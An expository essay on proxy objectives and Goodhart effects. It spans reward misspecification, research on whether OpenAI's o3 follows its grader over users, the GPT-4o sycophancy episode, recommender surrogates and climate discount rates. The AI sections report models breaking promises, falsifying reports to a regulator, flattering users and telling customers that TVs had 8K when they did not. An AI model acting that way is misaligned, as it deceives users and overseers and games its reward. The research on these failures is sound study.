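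In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. To know this, developers would need a mathematical description of the real goal, and they use a proxy because they lack one. Maier and colleagues consider the strong form a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. But not knowing how the errors are distributed doesn't show that they are heavy-tailed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and recommends testing each one under the pressure it will face in use. In the service's ordinary weeks, hours of content and earnings may rise together, but that is little evidence of what happens when a program takes hours from upkeep. If the proxy omits trust, the test also has to last long enough for the loss of trust to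 show.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents whose fixed objective scores only outcomes. One of its examples is a program that manages a power grid's software and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The program loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages now but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout later. Even a crude proxy can be useful, though, if optimisation is limited.

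Marklund and colleagues prove that a very capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of others. An extended version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes no link between groups. Real preferences have more structure than that, so a designer may need less information than the theorem implies. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent whose objective contains very little information can improve on the starting point if it stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. Developers already use similar limits when they stop training early or penalise a model for departing from an earlier version.

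### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

An owner who realises that trust matters might overcorrect and reward upkeep directly. Suppose an hour of upkeep scores 1.1 points and each unit of earnings scores 1. A week of seven hours of content and three of upkeep then scores 10.3, while a week of ten hours of upkeep scores 11 and earns nothing. This objective rewards upkeep for its own sake, although upkeep is useful only because it leads to later earnings.

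In chess, designers can easily avoid this error. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the standard solution, which is to score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and every other position as 0. Protecting the queen then matters only if it helps to win the game. In more complex tasks, designers often give some reward to states that usually lead to success.

Van Roy shows how this can go wrong, using an agent that moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0, and occasionally reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is -1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal state, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

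Suppose a full round takes 1,000 steps on average and the reward at the final goal, M, is 10,000. An agent that keeps going round earns about 10 per step. Now suppose the designer scores the intermediate state at 11 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Staying there scores 11 per step and going round still scores about 10, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. The bonus that caused this was 12, about a thousandth of M.

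In general, a designer makes this error by using a reward of the form

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V^*$$

where r is the true reward in a state, V* measures how good the state is for the rewards that follow, and β is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how far the designer confuses the two. Van Roy cites a theorem that, for any fixed β, however small, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state if the final reward is large enough and rare enough.

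Systems that learn their objective from people can make the same mistake. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of an agent and chooses the better one. If the agent doesn't reach the goal in either clip, the person will probably choose the one in which it gets closer. But the standard statistical model assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, so the system learns to treat being close as rewarding in itself. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, an agent trained this way on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stopped at the top.

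Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed one remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of the state in which it ends. The program learns both from the same choices, so it can value reaching the top of the ladder without rewarding the agent for every moment it spends there. Similarly, a terminal value for the online service counts trust once, at the horizon, according to what that trust will later earn, so building up trust that the program never uses doesn't raise its score.

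### Following the grader

Large language models also train on a proxy. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so developers can't tell from good training results which kind they have.

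*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users' preferences. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention these preferences. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

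The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model with the goal of helping users might infer that users shared it. The researchers also used documents about the wishes of OpenAI's leadership and about a fictional EU law, which served as a control.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive stages of one training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It describes 36 retrained copies of each version and 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the three other parties. The results changed much less over training when the documents set two of those three parties against each other, so the later versions had not simply become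 more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other sets.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

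| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test under that condition would have made it look safer. The two versions differed similarly in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

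To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. They measured an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after another group trained it in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. Averaged over the three comparisons with the grader, the gap in favour of the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison, the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 2 to 15 points. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had not learned its intended preference thoroughly.

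The evidence that training increased the tendency comes from a single run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short, and the models did not always recall the invented documents while working. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, which could widen the gap, but the researchers checked this and concluded that it did not adequately explain the result. They did not test whether the models neglected later effects. But a model that follows its grader has little reason to consider effects that appear only after the work is graded, such as the difficulty of maintaining code that passed its tests a year earlier.

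## Feeds and chatbots trained on early signals

Users usually rate a chatbot's answer before it has had any effect. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can press thumbs-up within seconds, but finds out only months later whether the advice was good. Recommendation feeds have the same problem, because a user clicks immediately but takes weeks to show a lasting interest. Companies train both kinds of system on early signals because these signals are plentiful, and some have published what happened when the early signals didn't match the later results.

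### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

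Several reward signals score the model's responses in training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can together make a chatbot favor flattering answers. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a new signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer still wins, by 0.70 to 0.58. If a second new signal with the same scores also gets 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60. A developer who tested each new signal separately would have seen no problem. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's two accounts of the episode do not give the real weights.

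OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward signal used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win quick approval would also do well in the test.

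Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable user data. It released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it says the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change may have contributed. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. OpenAI also did not report whether users were worse off later. It withdrew the update within days because of how the model behaved,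 before most long-term effects could have appeared.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some updates early. The first account also includes a plan to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in training, which requires a way to measure it.

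### Rating advice after the result is known

One way is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see the products' features, so the customer had to rely on what it said. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

Someone who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values:

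$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here U(s) is how good the result is for the customer if the facts are s. The first average uses b, the customer's beliefs after the conversation, and the second uses P, the beliefs of a separate simulator. In the study, the cheapest suitable product scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1. If a customer needs 8K and the assistant makes them 90% sure that a cheap television has it, they expect a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the television lacks 8K, the purchase scores −1.

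The hindsight method simulates the customer's decision and its result, and asks for a rating only after revealing whether the product was suitable. An inaccurate simulator can still help, because what the assistant tells the customer doesn't change how the simulator models the product. MONA instead hides results from the overseer, because an agent can learn to game approval that depends on real outcomes.

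During training, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. When the ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, whereas the hindsight model said none of the televisions did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, who each used one of the two assistants. Participants rated their assistant from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

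| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have found the two assistants equally good, or preferred the one that misled its customers. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o episode that early approval itself can cause harm, because the researchers changed only the timing of the feedback and measured the result.

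The setting favoured the method, though, because a simulator can reveal at once whether a television has 8K. The participants also read prepared replies and spent none of their own money on the products. The results of advice about a career or an illness depend on many later events, which a simulator would have to predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with several stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

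### How Google measured ad blindness

Google had a similar problem with search advertisements years earlier. Adding an advertisement to a results page brings more clicks immediately, but users who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Going from two advertisements to three raises total clicks by half if users click on each as often as before, but the total falls below its original level if they come to click on each more than a third less often.

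Running an A/B test for longer did not measure this learning well, because the immediate effect of extra advertisements varies with the season and with other changes to the system, which can hide a slow change in the users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a better design.

1. Researchers divide users into two groups at random and show one of them the changed advertisements, usually for about three months.
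2. They then show both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicks comes from what users learned in the first period.
3. To follow the learning while it happens, they also pick a fresh sample of ordinary users each day and show them the changed advertisements for that day only. These users and the long-exposed group see the same advertisements but have different histories.

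Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a curve of roughly the form

$$\Delta(t) = L\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. If half of the change took 30 days, a two-week test would detect only 28% of it, and a three-month test 88%.

In *Focusing on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) found that users became more or less willing to click on advertisements depending on the quality of those they had seen or clicked before, including the pages they led to. Google used these results to predict long-term effects from measurements it could make quickly. It had already changed its advertising auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and it cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues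 report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

Some effects take longer than three months to develop. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes a 21-month experiment on the internet radio service Pandora, and treats advertisements as an implicit price of free content. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that effects in this experiment could be more than twice as large after a year as at two months.

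### How a surrogate works

Few companies can wait a year before every decision, so many use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, use tumour size to predict mortality. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction:

$$\hat{Y} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S_1, S_2, \dots, S_k, X\,\right]$$

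Y is the later outcome, the S terms are early measurements, and X describes the person. An analyst fits this relationship to data on people whose later outcomes are known, then applies it to new people who have only early measurements. Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate a California job-training programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

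A podcast service could use the same method. Suppose past users who returned to a show the day after trying it listened on an average of 20 of the next 60 days, and the others listened on 5. If 30% of the people who try a new show return the next day, the predicted average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 days. If 40% return to another show, the prediction is 11 days, so the service recommends the second show more often, without waiting two months to measure how much people listen.

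### Tests at Spotify, Pinterest and Taobao

Spotify ranks podcasts that a user has not heard before by the number of listening days it expects from showing each one:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{user tries the show}) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\text{listening days in the next 60} \mid \text{tries it}\right]$$

An earlier version learned the second part only from people who had tried a show at least 60 days before, so it gave every new show the same default value for the first 60 days. The program in *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts the second part and updates its prediction with each day of listening. It learns from older shows how listening on one day relates to listening on later days, and it tracks how uncertain each prediction is. On recorded data, its predictions were fairly accurate after ten days.

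A two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users compared the two versions. With the new version, each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days. Across the whole row of recommendations, listening days rose by 7%, although people tried slightly fewer shows. Both versions optimized for 60-day listening, so the test measured the benefit of learning faster, not of choosing a long-term goal.

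A simulation with recorded listening data compared the goals more directly. A program that maximised next-day returns kept choosing worse shows however long it ran. The program with daily updates did almost as well as one given all 60 days of data at once, but without what it had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as the program that waited.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behaviour that preceded lasting use of Pinterest, an image-sharing service. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. People who clicked a lot seemed more likely to make this change, but they had also seen more images. When the researchers compared each person's clicks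 per image seen with that person's usual rate, more clicking went with less later use. Saving images and exploring chains of related images remained good signs of lasting use.

They then rewarded the ranking program for what users did after a recommendation in the same session, such as saving or downloading an image. The reward is a discounted sum of the values of these actions. The discount factor here assigns credit, since an action soon after a recommendation is more likely to have resulted from it. In tests of three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions by 0.36%. A session counted as successful if the user did something meaningful, such as saving an image or searching. Rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

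Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, worked on product search at Alibaba's shopping service Taobao. They point out that a score can predict sales well even if raising it would do little to increase them. They therefore trained their score to maximise an estimated effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1.05P) - Y(P)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(P)\,]}$$

P is a user's average score for the products shown, and Y is what that user spends over four days. When the score was trained only for its association with high sales, a 5% rise in P had an estimated effect on Y of 2.2%. Training for the effect, with an additional objective to stabilise learning, raised the estimate to 5.3%. Both estimates come from a model fitted to past data and may not account for every reason why some users both get high scores and spend more.

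In a 41-day A/B test, the new score raised sales by 0.36% compared with a conventional estimate of expected sales. The test did not include the version trained only for association, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training for the effect. When the researchers lengthened the sales horizon from one day to four, the average weight on clicks rose from 0.33 to 0.40, which favours products that people want to look at even if they don't buy at once.

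| Service | New system | Compared with | Length of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Daily updated prediction of 60-day listening | System that waits 60 days for results | Two months | 7% more listening days per recommendation shown |
| Pinterest | Reward for later downloads and screenshots | Ranking without that reward | Three to four weeks | 0.36% more successful sessions |
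| Taobao | Score trained for its effect on four-day sales | Conventional expected-sales score | 41 days | 0.36% higher sales |

The percentages are not comparable because Pinterest's covers the whole service, while Spotify's covers only listening that began with one row of recommendations. Spotify's result could therefore be large even if total listening hardly changed.

### How a surrogate fails

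A surrogate that predicts well among past users can become misleading when a company tries to raise it. Suppose the podcast service sends everyone who tries a show a pushy notification the next day. The share who return rises from 30% to 40%, so the surrogate predicts an increase from 9.5 to 11 listening days. But the extra people return only because of the notification and still listen on 5 days. If the notification also annoys everyone into listening on one fewer day, the true average falls to 8.5.

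Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the same danger in medicine, where an earlier study measured both the surrogate and the real outcome but a new one measures only the surrogate. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- People with a higher surrogate tend to have outcomes at least as good as everyone else's.
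- The action does not lower the surrogate.
- Among people with the same surrogate, those who receive the action do at least as well as those who don't.

The notification breaks the third condition. It lowers the number of days that people who return the next day listen, on average, from 20 to about 15, because the group now includes people who would not have returned without it. A platform can't detect this from old data if nobody in the data received such a notification. An expert at the workshop gave a similar example of a platform that finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then starts sending notifications every 7 days.

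The link between early and later behaviour can also come from a hidden cause. People with a lot of free time use a service more both this week and next year, so a change that gets busy people to click more this week may not increase their use next year. In the Pandora experiment, methods that relied on past behaviour often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

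Sigerson and colleagues collected several cases in which an early result later reversed.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some measures of quality from its feed ranking | About 0.4% more posts shown after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
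| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

In a milder case at Pinterest, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for images that people opened and left within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but when measured for longer, retention declined among less regular users. A half-second cut-off worked better for them. In a month-long test with separate cut-offs for regular and less regular users, the researchers saw positive trends in both groups.

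Most workshop participants thought reversals were rare and that published examples exaggerate their frequency because surprising results are more interesting. Researchers at Netflix compared the results of 200 A/B tests at two weeks and at two months, and 95% would have led to the same decision. An early reading of the outcome itself, such as the first week's activity, is often hard to improve on with a more complicated surrogate.

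This is good evidence about the first two months, but the Facebook reversals appeared only after one and two years. The record is also one-sided, because platforms usually stop experiments that begin badly. A company that judged the YouTube change on watch time at three weeks would have dropped it and missed the later gain. Sigerson and colleagues therefore conclude that companies need at least a few long experiments to check their surrogates, particularly for changes to content quality or prices, where reversals are more common.

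### Whether returning users are better off

An accurate surrogate for retention helps users only if people return because the service is good for them. The workshop participants agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes. Zou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, reviewed 228 papers on commercial recommenders and similarly found that shopping sites typically maximise total sales, while news and music services try to increase loyalty and time spent, which they can turn into subscriptions and advertising income.

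The interests of users and companies often coincide. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse as an experiment, people searched more to finish the same task and gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches would have mistaken the increase for success, but the drop in return visits correctly showed that the service was worse. Looking further ahead also led Google to show fewer mobile advertisements, which was better for users.

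But people also return out of habit, or because their friends use the same service. Someone who finds a recipe in two minutes may have got more from Pinterest than someone who scrolls for forty, yet Wang and colleagues count time spent as one measure of success. Higher sales at Taobao could mean that customers found better products or that they spent more than they meant to. None of the three studies reports asking users whether they had benefited, though Pinterest found that people hid and reported fewer images after it introduced the revised penalty.

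A longer follow-up does not settle this, because the company is still measuring returns or sales and not the user's benefit. If a feed keeps people up at night and they come back every evening, retention after two years looks as good as retention after two weeks. Their sleep is then an omitted attribute in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, as trust was for the online service that maximised hours of content.

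The hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping study come closer to measuring the user's benefit, because participants gave them after learning whether the product met their needs. A feed company could ask a random sample of users, some months after a change, whether the service had been worth their time. The sample would have to include people who had stopped using the service, since those who stay are likely to be more satisfied.

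## Discount rates in climate and public spending calculations

Carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet for centuries, so the people who decide today how much to allow will not live to see most of the results, whereas a company that misjudges its feed can usually find out within a year or two. Economists therefore calculate the results in advance, and the discount rate is one of the strongest influences on the answer.

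### From a discount rate to an emissions path

The best-known model of this kind is DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus built. It treats the world as a single economy with a single planner.

1. Labour, capital and technology produce output, and producing it emits carbon dioxide.
2. The planner divides the output between consumption, new capital and cutting emissions.
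3. The remaining emissions warm the planet, and the warming destroys part of later output.
4. The model converts the consumption of each period into wellbeing, discounts it and adds it all up.
5. A solver adjusts the plan for every period until the total is as high as possible.

The cost of cutting emissions comes early and most of the avoided damage comes late, so a higher discount rate favours smaller cuts. It does so by lowering the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A planner should prevent a tonne of emissions whenever doing so costs less than this value. Suppose a factory could prevent a tonne for $100, and the tonne would do $1,000 of damage at a single later date.

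| When the $1,000 of damage occurs | Present value at 3.1% | Present value at 1.4% | Present value at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | $217 | $499 | $741 |
| In 100 years | $47 | $249 | $550 |
| In 200 years | $2 | $62 | $302 |

At a discount rate of 3.1%, the factory should spend the $100 if the damage is 50 years away, but not if it is 100 years away. At 0.6%, it should spend the money even if the damage is 200 years away.

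In *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) solved an updated DICE at roughly these three rates for 1,001 versions of the climate, all consistent with past observations. The table gives the median results, with the social cost of carbon in 2020 dollars.

| Near-term discount rate | Social cost of carbon in 2023 | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes a year) | Year of net-zero emissions | Peak warming |
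|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | $26 | 45 | 2129 | 3.1°C |
| 1.4% | $439 | 15 | 2077 | 1.8°C |
| 0.6% | $1,759 | 2 | 2054 | 1.6°C |

At the highest discount rate, the best plan lets emissions grow beyond the 37 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2022. At the two lower rates, the planner starts by cutting emissions as fast as the model permits. The social cost of carbon is 68 times as high in the last row as in the first, whereas uncertainty about the climate makes the estimates within a row vary by a factor of three to five.

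Smith and colleagues chose the two lower rates because these produce paths that meet the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, and they say that the underlying parameters need not be economically meaningful. The runs therefore cannot be used to determine which rate is right. The runs also differ slightly because each assumes a different path for the other greenhouse gases, so discounting is not the only difference between them. Every run assumes that the planner knows in advance how sensitive the climate is, which no real government knows.

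### Two reasons to discount

The rates in these models come from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928. The formula discounts a later dollar for two separate reasons. Later people may be richer, so an extra dollar would do them less good. The planner may also count later wellbeing less merely because it is later, which is called pure time preference.

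To apply the first reason, economists need to measure how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. They usually assume that one more dollar adds c^(−η) to the wellbeing of someone who consumes c. A dollar is then worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η (eta) is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Suppose a society gives up one dollar of consumption this year and gets back 1 + r dollars next year. The discount rate is the r at which the gain in wellbeing exactly makes up for the loss:

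$$c_0^{-\eta} = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\; c_1^{-\eta}$$

Here c₀ and c₁ are consumption per person this year and next, and ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference. If consumption grows at a rate g, then c₁ = (1 + g)c₀, and the equation becomes

$$1 + r = (1+\rho)(1+g)^{\eta}, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad r = \rho + \eta g$$

With ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 2.5%. Most of that comes from growth, so a planner with no pure time preference (ρ = 0) would still discount later dollars at 2%.

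The growth term can also lower the discount rate. If warming made people poorer by 1% a year, an extra dollar would help them more later than now, and a planner with ρ = 1.5% and η = 1.45 would use a rate of about 0.05% instead of several per cent. DICE cannot represent a more ordinary version of this problem because it has only one average consumer. World consumption may double while a farmer whose land floods stays poor, and a dollar of damage to that farmer would matter as much then as it does today.

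### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. The Stern Review concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world output every year, now and forever. Avoiding the worst of the damage would cost about 1% of output a year, so Stern called for strong cuts in emissions immediately. Nordhaus agreed that governments should put a price on carbon but argued that it should start low and rise over time.

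| | Stern Review | Nordhaus, DICE-2016R |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Value of η | 1 | 1.45 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1.3% | about 1.9% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 4.25% |

Accounts of the dispute often give other figures for Nordhaus, partly because he revised them. The 2007 version of DICE set η at 2, and the 2016 version put the social cost of carbon at $31.

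Pure time preference explains only half of the difference between the rates, though people often describe the dispute as being about it alone. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's 0.1% and kept everything else, his rate would have been 2.85%. The rest of the difference comes from η and the growth forecast, and the forecast is not an ethical matter. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth $1.60 today at Nordhaus's rate, $6 at 2.85% and $25 at Stern's rate.

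Growth can also change the social cost of carbon in ways that can't be predicted from the discount rate alone. Smith and colleagues kept Nordhaus's ρ and η in their first scenario but expected slower growth, which lowered the discount rate from 4.25% to 3.1%. Their social cost of carbon was still lower than Nordhaus's, at $26 compared with $34 in the same dollars, partly because they also projected a smaller world population.

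Nordhaus and Stern disagreed about where a discount rate should come from. Nordhaus based his on the returns that people actually earn. At 4.25%, a dollar invested today becomes $64 in a century. At Stern's rate, spending that dollar on emissions cuts is worthwhile even if it prevents only $4 of damage a century from now. Nordhaus could reply that people living then would much rather have the $64.

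That comparison is fair only if someone actually invests the dollar, nobody spends the proceeds for a hundred years, and the money then goes to the people whom the warming harms. If the present generation would instead spend the dollar on itself, later people would suffer the $4 of damage and get nothing in return. Stern held that the choice of rate is an ethical one in any case. Market rates come from the decisions of people alive now, mostly about their own lifetimes, and people born in 2120 have no say in them.

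If a government uses Stern's 1.4% for climate policy but 4.25% for schools and railways, it will pass up investments that would have done future generations more good for the same money. An ethical argument for a low rate therefore applies to all public spending with distant benefits.

### The case against counting later wellbeing less

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit defended that view in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argue that distance in time does not excuse a harm, and ask readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert.

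At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, one death today counts as much as about 1,700 deaths in 500 years. ρ discounts wellbeing that is certain to occur, so this ratio doesn't depend on future people being richer or less likely to exist. Parfit compared this discounting to a rule that counts harm less for every yard between the victim and the person who causes it, which nobody would accept.

Cowen and Parfit agree that there are often good reasons to give less weight to a distant effect, but they argue that these reasons depend on something other than time and that a planner should account for each one directly. For example, forecasts of distant events are often less reliable, but a planner should handle this by multiplying each year's harm by its probability, not by adding a percentage point to the discount rate. A container of nuclear waste is more likely to leak in its thousandth year than in its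 first, so a higher discount rate would give the harm less weight just as it became more probable.

The same principle applies to wealth. The term ηg is a convenient proxy for how much less a dollar matters to richer people, but it gives losses the wrong weight when the people harmed are not richer than people today. A model with several regions can instead weight each group's losses according to how much that group consumes, regardless of when the losses occur.

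### Why a zero rate is hard to accept

If every later person counts as much as a living one, and there may be a great many of them, the living may owe them almost everything. The economist Partha Dasgupta made this objection to the Stern Review in 2007 with a simple model. Suppose all output comes from capital, and capital yields 4% a year. If a society saves a share s of its output, its capital and its consumption both grow by 4% × s a year. The Ramsey rule then gives

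$$4\% = \rho + \eta \times 4\% \times s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{4\% - \rho}{\eta \times 4\%}$$

With Stern's values, the saving rate s is 97.5%, which means that the present generation should live on a fortieth of its income so that later generations can be rich. No society saves close to that much, and few people think one should.

A higher η would lower the saving rate, because earlier people are poorer and a higher η gives more weight to the poor. With η at 2, the saving rate falls to 49%. But the same change would raise Stern's discount rate from 1.4% to 2.7%, which would weaken the case for strong climate policy.

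The better reply is that the model leaves out diminishing returns. In DICE, a 1% increase in capital raises output by only about 0.3%. Permanently saving more than about 30% of output would then in the end reduce consumption for every generation, including the later ones, because so much output would go into maintaining the capital. A planner who counts everyone equally would therefore never demand a savings rate of 97.5% for long, but can still demand large sacrifices. The parameters that Smith and colleagues report imply that consumption initially grows by about 1% a year in their high-rate scenario and about 4% in their low-rate one, probably because the more patient planner cuts consumption at the start to invest.

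Cowen and Parfit answer that if a sacrifice is too much to ask, a planner should set a limit on sacrifice. People already accept such limits on what they owe their contemporaries. A doctor can believe she has no duty to give up everything to treat strangers abroad without believing that those strangers matter less.

An endless future creates a more technical problem. Suppose generations alternate forever between good lives and bad ones, while a second future differs only in that generation two also has good lives. The second future is better for one generation and worse for none, so it should rank higher. But both futures contain infinitely many good generations and infinitely many bad ones, so the second is the first in a different order. If the order of generations does not matter, the two must rank equally, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

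In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved that any numerical ranking of endless futures that meets certain conditions has to favour earlier wellbeing in at least some cases. Among other conditions, the ranking must not jump when wellbeing changes slightly, must depend on what happens to the first generation, and must not change when everyone's position shifts by one period.

This is a strong argument against treating all generations in an endless future alike, but it gives almost no support to a rate such as 1.5%. A ρ of one in a million a year also makes the total finite, and so does a cut-off horizon, such as the year 2500 in the model Smith and colleagues used. Requiring equal treatment only when a finite number of generations change places also removes the contradiction, but the rankings economists can actually write down then leave some pairs of futures uncompared.

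The argument from special obligations comes closer to justifying a substantial rate. Most people think that parents may do more for their own children than for strangers. Kinship also weakens with each generation, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2019 that a generation may, on similar grounds, give each succeeding generation less weight than the one before.

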